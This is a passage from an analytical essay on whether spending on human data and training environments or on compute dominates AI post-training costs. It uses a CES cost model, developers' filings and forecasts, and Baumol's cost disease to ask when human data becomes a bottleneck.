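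If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments, and half of it fell in those six months, that half was about 8% of the $5.93 billion. For 2025, the same $1 billion was about a quarter of spending on research compute. Tom's Hardware's estimate covers a slightly broader category, which includes internal use, but most of the drop in share comes from growth in computing spending.

That bill is still growing quickly. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. If two-thirds of that went to research, roughly the share in early 2026, Anthropic would have to spend about $4 billion on environments that year to keep them at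 8%.

### A model of cost growth

Forecasts say little about why one kind of spending should grow faster than the other. The formula used above for Mechanize's argument isolates the effect of prices. It comes from a model in which a developer can get a given improvement, Y, from different combinations of H hours of human judgement and C units of computing:

Y = [ a × H^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × C^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

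The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of human judgement, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. An hour of judgement costs w and a unit of computing costs p. A developer that wants the improvement as cheaply as possible adjusts the combination until the last dollar spent on people adds as much as the last dollar spent on computing. This gives

H/C = [ a/(1 − a) ]^σ × (w/p)^(−σ)

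Multiplying both sides by w/p turns the ratio of quantities into a ratio of spending, which is the earlier formula with its constant written out:

wH/pC = [ a/(1 − a) ]^σ × (w/p)^(1 − σ)

The exponent 1 − σ combines two opposing effects of people becoming more expensive relative to computing. Each hour of work takes a bigger part of the budget, but the developer buys fewer hours for each unit of computing. The human share of spending rises if σ is below 1, because the higher price outweighs the drop in hours, and falls if σ is above 1, because the developer replaces people more readily.

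If pay rises by 5% a year and the price of computing falls by 30%, w/p is multiplied by 1.05/0.70 = 1.5 each year, about as much as in the earlier example with flat pay. The table extends this calculation over time for a developer that starts by spending a ninth as much on human data as on compute, the ratio in OpenAI's own forecasts for 2025.

| Elasticity (σ) | Yearly change in human ÷ compute spending | Ratio after five years | Years until the two are equal |
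|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50% | 0.84 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | +22% | 0.31 | 10.8 |
| 1 | none | 0.11 | never |
| 2 | −33% | 0.015 | never |

With σ at 0.5, the developer uses about 18% fewer hours of judgement per unit of computing each year, yet those hours take a growing share of its budget. This resembles Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s when studying the finances of the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while factories produce far more per worker. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and people who keep attending spend a growing share of their income on them.

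Evaluators are in a similar position. A doctor still takes about as long to read an answer as before, and her hourly rate depends on what she could earn in a hospital. The similarity ends when σ is 2, because the developer then substitutes much more computing for her work as its relative cost rises.

Even in the Baumol case, a fixed amount of post-training does not immediately become more expensive. Suppose people account for a tenth of its cost, and over a year their pay rises 5% while the price of computing falls 30%. The same hours and computing would then cost 0.1 × 1.05 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.735 times as much, a fall of about 26%. The total would rise only if people accounted for more than about 86% of the cost. At present, then, total spending on post-training can rise only if developers buy much more of it, whatever happens to evaluators' pay.

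### Longer rollouts, better methods and advance purchases

OpenAI's forecasts from 2025 seem to imply a high σ. They show the ratio of data spending to compute spending falling from 11% in 2025 to 8% in 2026. If w/p rose by half over that year, σ would have to be about 1.8 in the model to produce this fall. Human judgement and compute would then be good substitutes, which contradicts Mechanize's argument that expert tasks and compute are complements.

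Longer rollouts can explain the fall in human spending relative to compute without any substitution. The model assumes that people and computing combine in the same way every year, but attempts at a task have been getting longer. In the extreme case, σ is 0 and every task needs a fixed amount of expert work. If rollouts become five times as long in a year, as Epoch AI found at one point, and computing becomes 30% cheaper, the compute cost of a task rises 3.5-fold, while the expert's work costs 5% more. Human spending relative to compute then falls by 70%, even though the developer cannot replace any of the expert's work. With these price changes, rollouts have to grow by only 50% a year to cancel the rise in the human share.

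Better methods can raise or lower the ratio of spending on people to spending on computing. Skywork's guided labelling, for example, gets more use out of each human judgement. If such improvements let an hour of expert time produce 50% more useful judgement every year, the effective price of judgement would fall by 30%, as fast as the price of computing, and the ratio would stay the same at every value of σ. When σ is below 1, an algorithm that gets more out of each unit of computing has the opposite effect. It lowers the effective price of computing further, so people take a larger share of spending.

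The assumed prices may also be wrong in a particular year. If compute prices rose 40% in a year, as H100 rents did by spring 2026, and pay rose 5%, the ratio of pay to compute prices (w/p) would fall by a quarter. Human spending relative to compute would shrink by 13% if σ is 0.5 and grow by a third if σ is 2, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Developers also cannot adjust the two inputs as freely as the model assumes. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and owes Google and Amazon minimum payments into the 2030s. Data contracts are much shorter, often lasting weeks or a few months. Once a developer has committed to the chips, it saves nothing by leaving them idle, so it should compare the price of another task with the value of the chips' other uses. This makes good tasks more attractive than the price of computing alone would suggest.

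### Larger, faster-growing or limiting

When people call human data the main constraint on AI, they may mean that it costs more than compute, that its cost is growing faster, or that a shortage of it limits progress. Each claim needs different evidence and can be true without the others. Zhu and Kang, for example, treat high spending on human data as a sign of a coming bottleneck.

Human data costs OpenAI less than all of its research compute. Even the $8 billion planned for human data in 2030 is less than the $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on training in 2025.

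Whether data or compute spending grows faster depends on the period and the buyer. OpenAI's two data budgets doubled between 2024 and 2025 while its research compute grew about 1.8-fold, but the company forecasts that compute will grow much faster than data spending after 2025. Some data vendors have grown faster than their customers' computing bills. Even if data spending grew by 52% a year and compute by 22%, starting from OpenAI's 2025 ratio, data spending would take about ten years to overtake compute.

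An input limits progress, whatever its share of the total cost, when a little more of it would help much more than the same money spent on anything else. Consider a developer whose tasks each need $1,000 of expert work and $9,000 of computing. It has paid $9 million for enough computing to train on 1,000 tasks, but its vendors can deliver only 600 good ones. More computing would not help, because $3.6 million worth is already idle, while one more $1,000 task would let the developer use $9,000 of it. The shortage of human data therefore limits this developer, even though the 600 tasks cost only $600,000, about 6% of its total spending.

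The cost model excludes this situation because it assumes that developers can buy as many hours as they want at the going rate, and that they divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each input is equally useful. Under these assumptions no input is a bottleneck, because nothing stops developers from buying enough of it.

The effect of a shortage of evaluators on a developer depends on σ. If the developer can get only half the human judgement it would choose at current prices, another dollar's worth of human judgement would be 2^(1/σ) times as useful as another dollar's worth of computing. That is 4 times if σ is 0.5 and 1.4 times if σ is 2. Developers that can easily replace human feedback with AI feedback lose little from the shortage.

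In an ordinary market, a shortage of good tasks would not last, because buyers would offer more and the higher price would attract more suppliers. The developer in the example would gain from paying several thousand dollars for an extra task, and if every buyer bid that much, human data would soon become a much larger share of cost. The share can stay low only if higher prices bring in little additional good work, or bring it in slowly.

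Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that this happens. They call creating good tasks a key bottleneck, yet expect spending on compute to "dwarf" spending on environments. Both can be true if the shortage is of people who can manage and check the experts, because a higher hourly rate does not quickly produce more such people.

Compute can also limit progress. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic states in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can serve. The company shares its chips across all its work, so a shortage affects training as well as customers. The filing is stronger evidence than anonymous interviews because a company can face legal claims over false statements to investors. The unmet demand also makes the idle chips in the example less realistic, because Anthropic could use spare capacity to serve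 customers.

Anthropic could still lack good tasks in medicine or law while being short of chips overall. A few more tasks would then make better use of the computing it already sets aside for those fields, and more chips would help almost everywhere else. Lambert's view that developers leave millions of dollars' worth of purchased data unused also counts against a general shortage of data, though developers could still be short of data good enough to train on.
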